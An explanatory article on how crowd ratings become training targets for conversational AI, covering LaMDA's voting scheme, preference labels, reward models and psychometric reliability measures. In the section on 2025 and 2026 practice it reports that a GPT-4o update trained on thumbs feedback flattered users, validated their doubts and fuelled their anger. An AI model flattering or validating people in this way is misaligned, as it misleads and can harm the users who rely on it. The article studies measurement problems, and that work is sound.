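# How reliable crowd ratings are as training targets for conversational AI

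## How ratings of sensibleness or helpfulness become a training target

A conversational AI model is a language model that answers people in dialogue, such as ChatGPT or Claude. Developers build one in two broad stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across a very large body of writing. It becomes fluent and picks up a good deal of knowledge, but it has no particular tendency to answer well, because the text that plausibly follows a question on the internet may be a joke, an insult or another question. In post-training, developers adjust the model towards responses that people judge to be good.

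That adjustment requires a number for every response. Nobody has a formula for sensibleness, interestingness or helpfulness, so developers pay or ask people to judge a sample of responses, then train a model to predict those judgments for the rest. These people are called raters, though research papers also call them crowdworkers, annotators or labelers. The predicted judgment becomes the training target, the quantity that training increases.

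A training target built from these ratings partly reflects how sensible or helpful the responses are, but it also reflects the raters' habits. The balance depends partly on small procedural choices made in turning the ratings into a trained model.

### LaMDA's three questions

LaMDA, a family of dialogue models from Google, is a useful example because its developers documented their rating procedure closely. The largest version has 137 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) report in *LaMDA* that crowdworkers held 6,400 conversations with the model, each 14 to 30 turns long, on any topic they liked. The paper gives the total as 121,000 turns in one place and 61,000 in another. Other crowdworkers then rated the model's responses.

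Raters answered yes, no or maybe to up to three questions about each response: whether it made sense in context, whether it was specific to that context or would fit dozens of other conversations, and whether it was interesting, meaning that it would catch someone's attention or seem insightful, unexpected or witty. The last two questions guard against bland responses, which can score well on sensibleness alone. A trivial program that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok" scores 70 percent on sensibleness, better than some large dialogue models of the time.

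Raters see the question about specificity only if they answer yes on sensibleness, and the question about interestingness only if they answer yes on specificity. Thoppilan and colleagues count every unasked question as a no. Under the written instructions, raters who are in doubt should choose the negative answer. Five raters judge each response, and it receives a positive label for a quality only if at least three of them say yes, so a maybe has the same effect as a no.

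In one example from the paper, a user says "I love Eurovision" and the model replies "Me too. I love Eurovision songs." Suppose, for illustration, that three raters call this response sensible, one says maybe and one says no. The response is labeled sensible. The two raters who didn't say yes are not asked whether it is specific or interesting, but they are counted as voting no on both. The response therefore needs a yes from all three remaining raters to get either label. If all three call it specific and two of them then call it interesting, it is labeled specific but "not interesting", because only two of the five votes are yes, even though most of the raters who were asked found it interesting.

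The effect can be large. If each rater independently has an 80 percent chance of answering yes to each question they see, a response has a 94 percent chance of being labeled sensible, a 75 percent chance of being labeled specific and a 52 percent chance of being labeled interesting.

### From five votes to a ranking

Thoppilan and colleagues use the labels to fine-tune LaMDA (train it further on a smaller, chosen dataset) as a discriminator, so that it can score responses as well as write them. They format each rated example as a line of text containing the conversation, the response, the name of a quality and a 1 or a 0, and they train the model to predict only that last digit. For a new response, the probability that the model assigns to a 1 for sensibleness is P(sensible), and the other qualities work the same way.

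That line of text doesn't include the vote count. The Eurovision response is labeled 1 for sensibleness, the same as a response with five yes votes, and has the same weight in training. Some of the lost information about disagreement can be recovered across many borderline responses, because some panels will have split the other way and the discriminator will settle on a middling probability. But that probability estimates the chance that a majority of a five-person panel says yes, which differs from the share of people who would say yes. Majority voting makes opinion look more settled than it is. If 60 percent of raters would say yes, a panel yields a positive label 68 percent of the time, and if 80 percent would, it does so 94 percent of the time.

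When LaMDA answers a user, it drafts several candidate responses. The system drops any candidate whose predicted safety falls below a threshold, a score that rests on separate ratings, and ranks the rest by

3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

The system sends the user the top-ranked candidate. The developers gave sensibleness triple weight because that worked well across their metrics. A candidate that scores 0.1 lower on P(sensible) must therefore score more than 0.3 higher on the other two combined to rank higher. The rank of responses like the Eurovision one thus depends mostly on sensibleness, the question on which the raters split three to two, and the weighted sum doesn't account for that split.

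Thoppilan and colleagues also used the discriminators' scores to select training data. They ran the discriminators over 2.5 million turns of dialogue from the pre-training data, kept 800,000 turns that scored as safe, sensible, specific and interesting, and fine-tuned LaMDA to write like them. Majority votes on at most 121,000 responses therefore helped determine which third of the 2.5 million turns the model would imitate.

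For evaluation, panels of five again rate the model's responses, here to a fixed set of 1,477 dialogues, and a response again counts as a full success if at least three raters vote yes. The finished model scores 92.3 percent on sensibleness. Because a response that two of the five raters found confusing adds as much to that score as one that all five accepted, the score doesn't show whether training moved the model towards responses that all raters accept or those that only a bare majority accepts.

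### Choosing between two responses

More commonly, raters compare responses instead of grading them. A rater sees two responses to the same message and picks the better one, and the record of that choice is called a preference label. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, collected these labels. Crowdworkers chatted with a model about anything they wanted help with, saw two responses at each turn, and chose the more helpful and honest one before continuing. For a separate dataset, they tried to provoke harmful responses and chose the more harmful of the two.

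Bai and colleagues largely left "helpful" undefined and let raters follow their own intuitions, hoping that a large, varied dataset would be as useful as a small one with intensive checks. Raters could also mark how strongly they preferred a response. The researchers dropped choices at the weakest setting and weighted the rest equally, so the data contain no ties and don't distinguish mild preferences from strong ones. The data also show little disagreement between raters, because the person holding the conversation makes the choice and each comparison normally gets a single vote.

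To turn choices into scores, Bai and colleagues use the formula of the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank things from paired comparisons. It gives each response a score r and sets the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B at

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

The reward model is a language model that takes a conversation and a response as input and outputs a score for the response. The predicted chance that a rater will prefer one response to another depends only on the gap between their scores. Equal scores give 50 percent, and the higher-scoring response gets 73 percent with a gap of one, 88 percent with a gap of two and 95 percent with a gap of three. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

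The formula converts disagreement among raters into a difference in quality. If 73 percent of raters prefer response A and 27 percent prefer response B, A scores one unit higher. That is reasonable when raters share a taste and waver between two close responses, but less so when 73 percent firmly prefer a short answer and 27 percent firmly prefer a long one. The best-fitting score gap is the same in both cases, so a policy trained on it will treat the larger group's taste as a modest advantage in quality.

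The policy is the conversational model itself. It writes responses to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Because this process can carry the policy a long way from the model it started as, the total reward includes a penalty:

total reward = r − λ × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities for responses have moved from those of the starting model, and it is zero when the two are identical. The penalty is this divergence multiplied by the constant λ. Bai and colleagues set λ at 0.001 and report divergences that were typically under 100, so the penalty was typically below 0.1. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a gap of 0.1 shifts a preference only from 50 percent to 52.5 percent, so in that project, at least, the penalty did little to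 offset the reward model's scores. Bai and colleagues themselves suspected that it might be wholly unnecessary.

Some developers skip the reward model and train the policy directly on preference labels. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists the advantages of keeping the reward model, which are that it can be trained with ordinary supervised learning, developers can test it in isolation, and the policy can train on prompts that nobody has rated. Anthropic's main dataset held about 140,000 comparisons, while its policies trained on about 506,000 prompts, 369,000 of them written by a language model. People therefore never see most of the responses that shape the policy, and any consistent mistake in the raters' choices can affect how the reward model scores all of them.

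### Errors that average out and errors that do not

Ratings can depart from the quality they are supposed to measure, partly because people judge the same response differently. Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers on only about 63 percent of comparisons, while chance would produce 50 percent agreement.

Raters' judgments can also drift over time, either because the same people change or because new people replace them. Bai and colleagues warn that their pool of crowdworkers changed during the project. When some models' scores were closer together than in an earlier experiment, they attributed this mainly to a technical change in how the models generated text. But they said that the mix of raters might also have changed, or that raters might have come to expect more after getting used to better models.

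The remaining source is the rater population, since different people might have given different ratings. That population can be very small. At one stage, roughly 20 crowdworkers produced about 80 percent of Anthropic's data. The researchers chose which workers to keep mainly by how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, because this was easier to check than the workers' judgment.

What any of this does to a training target depends on whether the errors point in the same direction. A simple way to write the rating that rater j gives to response i is

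rating = quality(i) + shared bias(i) + random error(i, j)

Averaging ratings from n raters reduces random error but preserves both the quality being measured and any bias the raters share. The variance of the random error falls in proportion to 1/n, so using four times as many raters halves its typical size. Reliability coefficients, the usual measures of how consistent ratings are, reflect the random error and can be high even when the shared bias is large.

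LaMDA used a majority vote of raters to label responses. Suppose 60 percent of all available raters would call a certain response sensible, and they are right. Five raters would then reach the correct label 68 percent of the time, 25 raters about 85 percent, and 101 raters about 98 percent. Now suppose the 60 percent are wrong, because the response contains a confident falsehood that most people do not notice. The same percentages are then the chance of a wrong label, so paying for more raters makes the error nearly certain.

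Bai and colleagues found an error of this kind. They told raters that lying isn't helpful, yet raters often preferred responses with web links that did not work. The researchers had not expected raters to do much fact-checking, and a link makes an answer look well supported even if nobody clicks on it. More raters who judged answers the same way would only have confirmed the preference.

Rater disagreement, drift over time and the makeup of the rater pool do not map one-to-one onto random error and shared bias. A rater's occasional mistakes add random error. If the whole pool grows stricter over a few months, the bias is shared, and a model rated in spring will look better than an equally good one rated in autumn. A preference common to one age group looks like random disagreement in a mixed pool but becomes shared bias in a pool drawn mostly from that group. To tell these cases apart, a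 researcher needs to know who gave each rating and when.

Thoppilan and colleagues write that they "did not examine patterns of disagreement between crowdworkers" when developing LaMDA. They also made only limited efforts to compare crowdworkers' ratings with experts' or to refine the instructions through repeated trials, citing the complexity of capturing subjective judgments. They acknowledge that people aged 25 to 34 were overrepresented. According to their demographic tables, that group made up 56 percent of the people who held conversations for the safety data and 34 percent of the safety raters. They give no such table for the raters who judged sensibleness, specificity and interestingness, the qualities in the ranking formula. The published account does not show whether the two dissenters in a typical three-to-two vote were careless or belonged to a group that regularly sees such responses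 differently.

### Human ratings in 2025 and 2026

People no longer supply the whole reward. When a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, developers can reward correctness directly. For open-ended tasks, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a shift towards rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria. A language model grades each response against these criteria, and the grades are combined into a single score. *JudgmentBench* (2026) identifies rubrics and pairwise preferences as the two dominant forms of supervision where no automatic check exists. Some research gives people only a minor role. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), the reward consists of rubrics, overall scores and code-based checks, and three non-expert annotators compare pairs of responses afterwards as a sanity check.

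The large developers still use human judgments. Anthropic reports in its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that it engages workers through data-work platforms for "preference selection," safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data among the material for reinforcement learning, but does not show how much came from human judges and how much from AI. Schwartz's *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers* (2026) cites a 404 Media report that OpenAI has human "AI trainers" who rate quality.

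Ordinary users have become raters too. Anthropic states that it may use chats for training when users send feedback through the thumbs buttons. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case in which this kind of feedback probably did harm. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, and for an April 2025 update to GPT-4o it added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days.

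In its early assessment, OpenAI blamed several changes that had together weakened the main reward signal, and added that user feedback can favour agreeable responses. If many users share that preference, collecting more clicks measures it more precisely but doesn't correct for it. OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users before the launch, and the results, which also included thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, looked good.

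## How psychometrics measures the reliability of ratings

Psychometrics is the study of how to measure qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as reading ability or anxiety. Much of it grew out of examinations. An essay has no correct score and two examiners often disagree about it, so a school has to decide how far to trust the mark. Developers who train a model on ratings of helpfulness face the same problem and can use most of the examiners' tools.

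### True scores and error

Classical test theory, the oldest of these tools, begins with one equation:

observed score = true score + error

"True" has a narrow meaning here. The true score of a response is the average rating it would get if an endless series of raters from the same pool judged it. The error is the distance between one actual rating and that average. Errors defined this way are unrelated to true scores, so the variances of the two parts add up, and reliability is the true part's share:

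reliability = variance of true scores / variance of observed scores

If ratings on a seven-point scale have a variance of 2.0, and real differences between responses account for 0.8 of it, the reliability is 0.4. Researchers can't observe true scores, but they can estimate reliability by having two raters judge the same responses. If the raters' errors are independent and similar in size, the correlation between their ratings equals the reliability, because only the true scores make the ratings rise and fall together.

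The coefficient depends on the responses as much as on the raters. In the example, the error variance is 1.2. If the next batch of responses is more uniform and the true variance drops to 0.4, reliability falls to 0.25, even though the raters are working exactly as before. Reliability can therefore fall as a developer's model improves, only because bad answers have become rare.

The true score, as classical test theory defines it, also includes any bias shared by the whole pool of raters, and the theory has no separate term for that bias.

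### Agreement beyond chance

Many ratings are categories rather than scores, and for these researchers usually report agreement. Suppose two raters, Ana and Ben, say whether each of ten responses is helpful:

| Response | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Ben | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | no |

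They give the same answer eight times, so raw agreement is 80 percent. Some of that would happen even if neither had read the responses. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Ana says yes 70 percent of the time and Ben 50 percent. Two people answering at random at those rates would both say yes in 35 percent of cases (0.7 × 0.5) and both say no in 15 percent (0.3 × 0.5), so chance agreement is 50 percent. With observed agreement of 80 percent, kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

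Krippendorff's alpha uses disagreement instead, and equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. The chance figure comes from pooling all 20 answers, 12 yes and 8 no. Two answers drawn at random from that pool differ with probability 2 × 12 × 8 / (20 × 19), or 0.505. Ana and Ben differ on 20 percent of responses, so alpha is 1 − 0.20/0.505, which is also 0.60.

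Alpha is popular for crowd ratings because it works with any number of raters, with missing answers and with several kinds of scale (Krippendorff, 2011, *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*). On a numerical scale, it weights each disagreement by the squared distance between the two answers. In one of Krippendorff's worked examples, with four observers, alpha is 0.74 if the five possible values are treated as names and 0.85 if they are treated as numbers. Two published alphas are therefore comparable only if they were calculated with the same measure of distance.

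Ana and Ben now rate ten better responses. Both say yes to the first eight, Ana alone rejects the ninth, and Ben alone rejects the tenth. Raw agreement is still 80 percent. But each says yes 90 percent of the time, so chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 percent, and both kappa and alpha are slightly negative. Krippendorff gives a milder case in which two observers agree on 60 percent of items and alpha is only 0.095. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) call this pattern a paradox in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*.

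The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed a different estimate of chance agreement. His coefficient for two categories, AC1, sets it at 2π(1 − π), where π is the overall share of yes answers. This estimate never exceeds 50 percent, and it shrinks as the answers become more lopsided. For the better responses, it is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18 percent, which gives an AC1 of (0.80 − 0.18) / 0.82 = 0.76.

| | Mixed responses | Nearly all good |
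|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.60 | −0.11 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.60 | −0.06 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.62 | 0.76 |

Kappa can also be much lower than percent agreement in real data. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, pairs of clinicians agreed on the diagnosis of a rare personality disorder in 88 to 100 percent of cases, yet one pair had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757. Researchers who find kappa too low in such cases tend to prefer AC1.

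For a training target, though, the low kappa is informative. Ana and Ben agree that most of the second batch is helpful, but they never reject the same response. A reward model has to learn which responses are worse, and these labels contain no consistent information about that. AC1 suits a different purpose, such as checking whether raters would report the same overall share of acceptable answers. The familiar verbal grades for kappa, such as "moderate" and "substantial", don't apply to AC1, as *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* notes. The alpha values that Google published for Meena, an earlier chatbot whose raters also answered yes-or-no questions, need to be interpreted with the same care.

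### One rater or the average of several

For numerical ratings, the usual coefficient is the intraclass correlation. In its simplest form, it gives the reliability of a single rating as the variance between responses divided by the sum of that variance and the variance among ratings of the same response. If a developer averages several ratings of each response, the average is more reliable than a single rating, by an amount that can be derived in a few steps.

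Let r be the reliability of one rating, and set the total variance to 1. The true variance is then r and the error variance is 1 − r. Averaging k independent ratings leaves the true part alone and divides the error part by k, so the reliability of the average is r / (r + (1 − r)/k). Multiplying top and bottom by k gives the formula that Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910:

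reliability of the average = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, tested the formula on new data. They had crowdworkers re-rate the similarity of 353 word pairs from an existing dataset in two separate rounds, with 13 ratings per pair in each. Single ratings from the two new rounds had an alpha of 0.574, while averages of 13 had an alpha of 0.940. The formula closely predicted how reliability rose as more ratings were averaged, even when it was applied to only two ratings per pair. Wong and Paritosh object that many papers report the reliability of single ratings for datasets that are used in averaged form.

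Anthropic's preference data normally contain one vote per comparison, so the single-rater reliability figure describes each label. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of mean ratings, but LaMDA's labels are majority votes of five, and Wong and Paritosh knew of no equivalent formula for majority votes.

A single rating of a conversation is much less reliable than a single rating of a word pair. Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026), in *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, recruited 124 crowdworkers to judge 200 conversations about films on 18 qualities, and kept the 117 who passed their quality checks. A single rating had a reliability of 0.30 for accuracy and for satisfaction, and 0.12 for how human the recommender seemed. Averaging about five ratings per conversation raised these reliabilities to 0.69 and 0.41. The Spearman–Brown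 formula implies that reaching 0.8, a common minimum, would take ten raters per conversation for satisfaction and 30 for humanness.

Müller and colleagues also report a simpler intraclass correlation of exactly zero for 17 of the 18 qualities, and they attribute it to some raters being stricter than others. That explanation is doubtful because both of their formulas include strictness in the denominator, so the two results should be close, as they are for the eighteenth quality. The zeros seem more likely to come from a fault in the estimation than from the raters.

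Five ratings per item may also be too few to show that one model beats another. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2026) concludes that for many common metrics even five to ten are not enough.

### Splitting the error into its sources

Classical test theory has a single error term, so it can't show whether a developer should hire more raters or ask the existing ones again. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and his colleagues developed from the 1960s on, splits the error by source. If several raters score the same responses on more than one occasion, the variance of a rating divides into seven components. The shares below are invented:

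| Component | What it means for helpfulness ratings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Some responses get better ratings from people in general | 30% |
| Rater | Some people are stricter with everything (severity) | 15% |
| Occasion | Everyone is stricter on some days | 2% |
| Item × rater | A person likes particular responses more than others do | 20% |
| Item × occasion | A response appeals more on some days | 3% |
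| Rater × occasion | One person is stricter on some days | 5% |
| Remainder | Slips and everything else | 25% |

Only the first component is signal. How much of the rest counts as error depends on how the scores are used (Kishore, 2026, *How many prompts, models, and runs?*). If each score is judged on its own, for instance against a pass mark, every other component is error, and the reliability of one rating is 0.30. If the scores are used only to rank responses, and the same people rate all of them on the same occasions, differences in severity don't affect the ranking. The error then includes only the other components that involve the item and the remainder, so the reliability is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.20 + 0.03 + 0.25) = 0.38.

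To plan a study, a researcher divides each component by the number of raters or occasions it would be averaged over. If one rater rates each response once on each of five occasions, the remainder and the item-by-occasion part shrink to a fifth, but the part due to that rater's tastes stays the same, and the reliability of the ordering rises to 0.54. Getting the same number of ratings from five raters, who each rate every response once, raises it to 0.71.

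Adding items makes comparisons between models more reliable, up to a limit set by the number of raters, but it doesn't make the score of any one response more reliable. *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) reports an extreme case, a benchmark on which three people judged the emojis that language models produced for 290 sentences. Differences in how high the annotators rated overall made up 22 percent of the total variation, while differences between the language models, which the benchmark exists to measure, made up 0.7 percent. Claude 3 Haiku ranked third with all three annotators, but first, fourth or last when one was left out, depending on which one. Reaching a reliability of 0.8 would take 27 annotators, and no number of sentences would be enough with only three.

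The same logic applies to preference data. When a few crowdworkers supply most of the comparisons, as they did for a time at Anthropic, collecting another 100,000 comparisons from the same people will average out their occasional mistakes but won't remove the effect of their personal tastes.

### What comparing two responses removes

Collecting comparisons instead of scores changes which components matter. Write one rater's score for a response as the sum of its quality, the rater's severity, the rater's particular taste for that response, and a slip. If the same person judges responses A and B, the difference between the two scores is

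[quality(A) − quality(B)] + [taste(A) − taste(B)] + [slip(A) − slip(B)]

A rater's severity doesn't affect which of two responses they prefer, because it lowers both scores by the same amount. This is an advantage of preference labels over yes-or-no questions like LaMDA's, where a strict rater may reject two responses that a lenient rater accepts.

The subtraction does not cancel the taste terms, which are the item-by-rater interaction. A person who dislikes long answers, for example, will repeatedly choose the shorter response. Switching from free-standing scores to comparisons removes only severity and day-to-day strictness. With the invented shares above, this raises the reliability of a single judgment from 0.30 to 0.38 and leaves most of the error in place.

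### The many-facet Rasch model

Variance components describe a pool of raters as a whole. To find out which rater is harsh, and to correct for it, psychometricians use the many-facet Rasch model. The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch devised the original for tests with right and wrong answers, and John Linacre extended it to raters in 1989. It gives the log-odds that a rater picks grade k rather than the grade just below it:

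log [P(k) / P(k − 1)] = θ − δ − ρ − τ(k)

θ is the quality of the response, δ is how hard it is to score well on the question (accuracy may be harder than politeness), ρ is the rater's severity, and τ(k) is the height of the step up to grade k. All four are on the same scale. If θ − δ − τ(k) equals 1, a rater with a severity of 0 who is choosing between grades k − 1 and k picks k 73 percent of the time, and a rater with a severity of 1 does so 50 percent of the time. For a yes-or-no question, the model has the same curve that the Bradley–Terry model uses for preferences, with the rater's severity in place of the second response's quality.

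Software estimates all the terms together from the full set of ratings, which works only if raters overlap in the responses they rate. If one group of people rates one set of responses and another group rates a different set, the model can't separate the effect of harsh raters from that of bad responses.

The estimates of ρ give rater severity directly. Detecting a halo effect, in which a general impression of a response affects the scores on every question, takes another step. The researcher subtracts the scores that the model predicts from the scores a rater gave. If the differences for that rater's accuracy, clarity and politeness scores rise and fall together, a common impression is probably influencing all three.

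The subtraction matters because good answers tend to be good in several ways at once. Müller and colleagues report a pronounced halo effect in their film conversations because average scores for satisfaction, trust, accuracy and other qualities were correlated, but accurate recommenders may well earn trust too. Correlating the residuals left after subtraction is a better method, but its results depend on which raters the statistical model includes. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) used this method to measure halo in trained human essay raters. The correlations were 0.00 to 0.26 when the model included only people, and 0.36 to 0.59 for the same people when it also included language models. Sunkavalli concludes that halo figures from different studies can't be compared.

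*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a psychometric guide to tests of how well people work with AI, warns that raters' severity can change over time and needs monitoring. If ratings are dated, a researcher can estimate each rater's severity, ρ, separately for each week and see whether one person is moving away from the others. If the whole pool grows stricter together, however, the change will look like a decline in the responses, unless the raters also keep judging a fixed set of old ones. Sunkavalli tried this fixed-set method on language models that grade text, rather than on crowdworkers. Scoring 20 essays before and after an update to the model was enough to detect each of four changes in severity with a probability of at least 86 percent. The fifth and smallest change needed about 100 essays.

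### Whether groups read "helpful" in the same way

A difference in severity between two groups of raters is harmless because a single correction removes it. A more serious problem arises if the groups interpret the question differently. Psychometricians say that a questionnaire has measurement invariance when people who see the same underlying quality give the same answers regardless of group. They usually test this in stages, checking first whether answers to the same questions vary together in each group, then whether each question is equally strongly related to the underlying quality across groups, and finally whether each question has the same starting level across groups.

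A question shows differential item functioning when groups of raters score it differently even after accounting for how strict each group is overall. Suppose raters under 30 and over 60 both score responses for accuracy, clarity and politeness, as parts of helpfulness. If the older group is half a unit stricter on all three, the groups differ only in severity. If it matches the younger group on accuracy and clarity but is a full unit stricter on politeness, the groups disagree about what counts as polite, and any total that includes politeness means something different for each group. Researchers can test for this by adding a term for the combination of group and question to the Rasch model and checking whether it differs from zero.

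The test compares the groups on responses of equal estimated quality, and that estimate comes from the other questions. If the groups differ in the same direction on every question, one group will just appear to rate more severely. The test can't be run on a dataset in which each rater answers only one question, "which response is more helpful?" Researchers can still check whether the groups rank the same responses differently, if they recorded each rater's group.

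### Correcting human ratings of AI output

Testing companies have used models that correct for rater effects for decades, but AI developers rarely do. In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) applied one of these, the many-facet Rasch model, to ratings OpenAI had released from its summarization research. Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries of 639 news articles on factual accuracy, coherence, content coverage and overall quality, using a scale from 1 to 7. The summaries came from 19 sources, most of them language models, and the dataset holds 6,312 ratings.

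Agreement was modest on the 371 summaries with at least two raters. A version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for factual accuracy. Raters gave exactly the same factual accuracy score 68.5 percent of the time, but kappa was lower because most raters gave a 7 to most summaries, as in Ana and Ben's second batch. Three raters were lenient and three were relatively severe according to the Rasch estimates. Rater 10, one of the severe raters, also stayed close to the middle of the scale.

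Correcting for these habits changed the models' ranking. The two models with the highest raw averages had learned from example summaries, and a model trained with human feedback came third. After the correction, two models trained with human feedback scored higher than every other model and the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that raw averages can lead developers to choose the wrong system.

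There are reasons to doubt that severity caused the whole change. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they took on, so a harsh rater lowers every model's average by about the same amount. A simpler Rasch-type model without any terms for raters had already lifted one of the human-feedback models to second place, so part of the change comes from how Rasch-type models treat the seven-point scale. The researchers also had to fit the model separately for each of the 19 sources, because they could not estimate a joint version. Separate fits don't automatically share a zero point, so averages from different fits are hard to compare. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call the work a proof of concept, and its finding about individual raters is firmer than its new ranking.

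### Human raters and AI judges on one scale

AI judges now do much of the grading that people once did, and several researchers have used Rasch models to compare the two. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine language models answer ten questions about social media comments, from whether a comment was disrespectful to whether it called for genocide. The human scale came from 11,143 people's ratings of 50,070 comments. All nine models called comments hateful more readily than the median person did. But in 30 of the 90 combinations of model and question, the model was significantly stricter or more lenient than its own overall severity predicted. The models applied the general label "hate speech" more readily than expected but were generally less likely to report dehumanization, violence or genocide, which they seemed to interpret more literally. This is differential functioning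 of the kind described above, with people and machines as the two groups.

The same data show that agreement can reveal little about whether a rating scale works. On the question about violence, the models had an alpha of 0.758, but they did not use the five grades in a sensible order, so a higher grade did not reliably mean a more violent comment.

Sunkavalli had 12 AI judges score 977 Brazilian student essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. On average, the most lenient judge scored 30 points above the human marks and the harshest 189 below. Yet all 12 judges' scores correlated with the human marks at between 0.47 and 0.56, because a constant difference in level does not affect correlation. On a set of English essays, the AI judges' averages were spread over 15 to 33 percent of the scale, while two trained people differed by about 1 percent. However, *Judging the Judges*, a Rasch analysis of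 an English language arts dataset, found that a language model matched a human expert's overall severity.

Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, tested whether people and AI judges find the same cases hard to judge. They fitted one Rasch model to eight human raters and another to 17 AI judges, who had all scored the same 1,600 summaries. The two sets of quality estimates had a correlation of 0.37. To estimate how hard each summary was to judge on each question, the researchers measured how far the actual scores lay from the predicted ones. The correlation between the two sets of difficulty estimates was only 0.15. When they kept just the three human experts and the larger AI judges, the rank correlation rose to 0.69 for quality but was still only 0.09 for difficulty.

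Averaging human and AI ratings should help if people and machines make errors on different cases. In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, Song, Lee and Jiao (2025) found that two human raters were more reliable overall than seven AI judges on 120 essays by learners of Chinese, and that composite scores from both groups improved reliability. Asking one AI judge repeatedly helps much less. Sunkavalli's judges needed at most two repeats for their own scores to agree at a level of 0.80, but the extra repeats did not make them as accurate as a second trained person.

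### Why a reliable rating can still be invalid

A bias that all raters share raises reliability, because it counts as part of the true score. Suppose quality has a variance of 1 across responses and random error also has a variance of 1, so the reliability of one rating is 0.50. If all raters also favour long answers, and this adds a variance of 0.5 unrelated to quality, reliability rises to 1.5/2.5, or 0.60, even though the ratings now measure quality less well. With ten raters, the reliability of the average is 0.94, but its correlation with quality is only 0.79, and adding more raters cannot raise that correlation above 0.82.

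In his tutorial, Kishore simulated ratings of 120 polite requests by three AI judges and three people, and gave only the AI judges a preference for longer requests. Repeated runs of the same judge agreed with an alpha of 0.91 to 0.94. The average over three judges and four wordings of the instructions had a generalizability coefficient of 0.93 and a correlation of 0.88 with the human average. None of these figures showed the bias, which appeared only when he checked whether the gap between AI and human scores grew with the length of the request.

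That check worked because the simulated people did not share the preference. When human raters have the bias, a validity check needs evidence from outside the ratings. For helpfulness, a specialist could verify the facts in an answer, or someone could run its code or open the links that raters saw but did not open.

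## How often raters agreed in published datasets

Checking ratings against outside evidence is expensive, so developers more often measure how far raters agree with each other. Several large developers published agreement figures between 2019 and 2023, before they shifted much of the rating to rubrics and AI judges. The figures don't describe current practice, and the tasks behind them differ too much for a direct comparison of percentages. They still give a rough idea of how much a training label depended on which rater saw a response.

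### Sensibleness and specificity

The first two of LaMDA's three questions come from Meena, a smaller chatbot that Google announced in 2020. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) had crowdworkers judge Meena's responses to 1,477 fixed conversations, with five raters for each response. Two raters agreed on sensibleness 76 percent of the time and on specificity 66 percent of the time, averaged over several versions of the model. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.42 for sensibleness and 0.30 for specificity. As with LaMDA, a no on sensibleness counts as a no on specificity, so some of the disagreement about specificity may be about sensibleness.

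The researchers settled on these two questions after several rounds of pilot studies, partly because more subjective questions lowered agreement. LaMDA's developers later added interestingness, which seems more subjective than either.

Adiwardana and colleagues consider the agreement reasonable because the questions are subjective and the final results are always averages over all of a chatbot's responses. This reasoning holds for Meena because Google used the ratings only to compare finished chatbots, and random errors on single responses largely cancel out in an average over 1,477 of them. It holds less well for LaMDA, where a model learned from the same kind of labels which individual responses were good.

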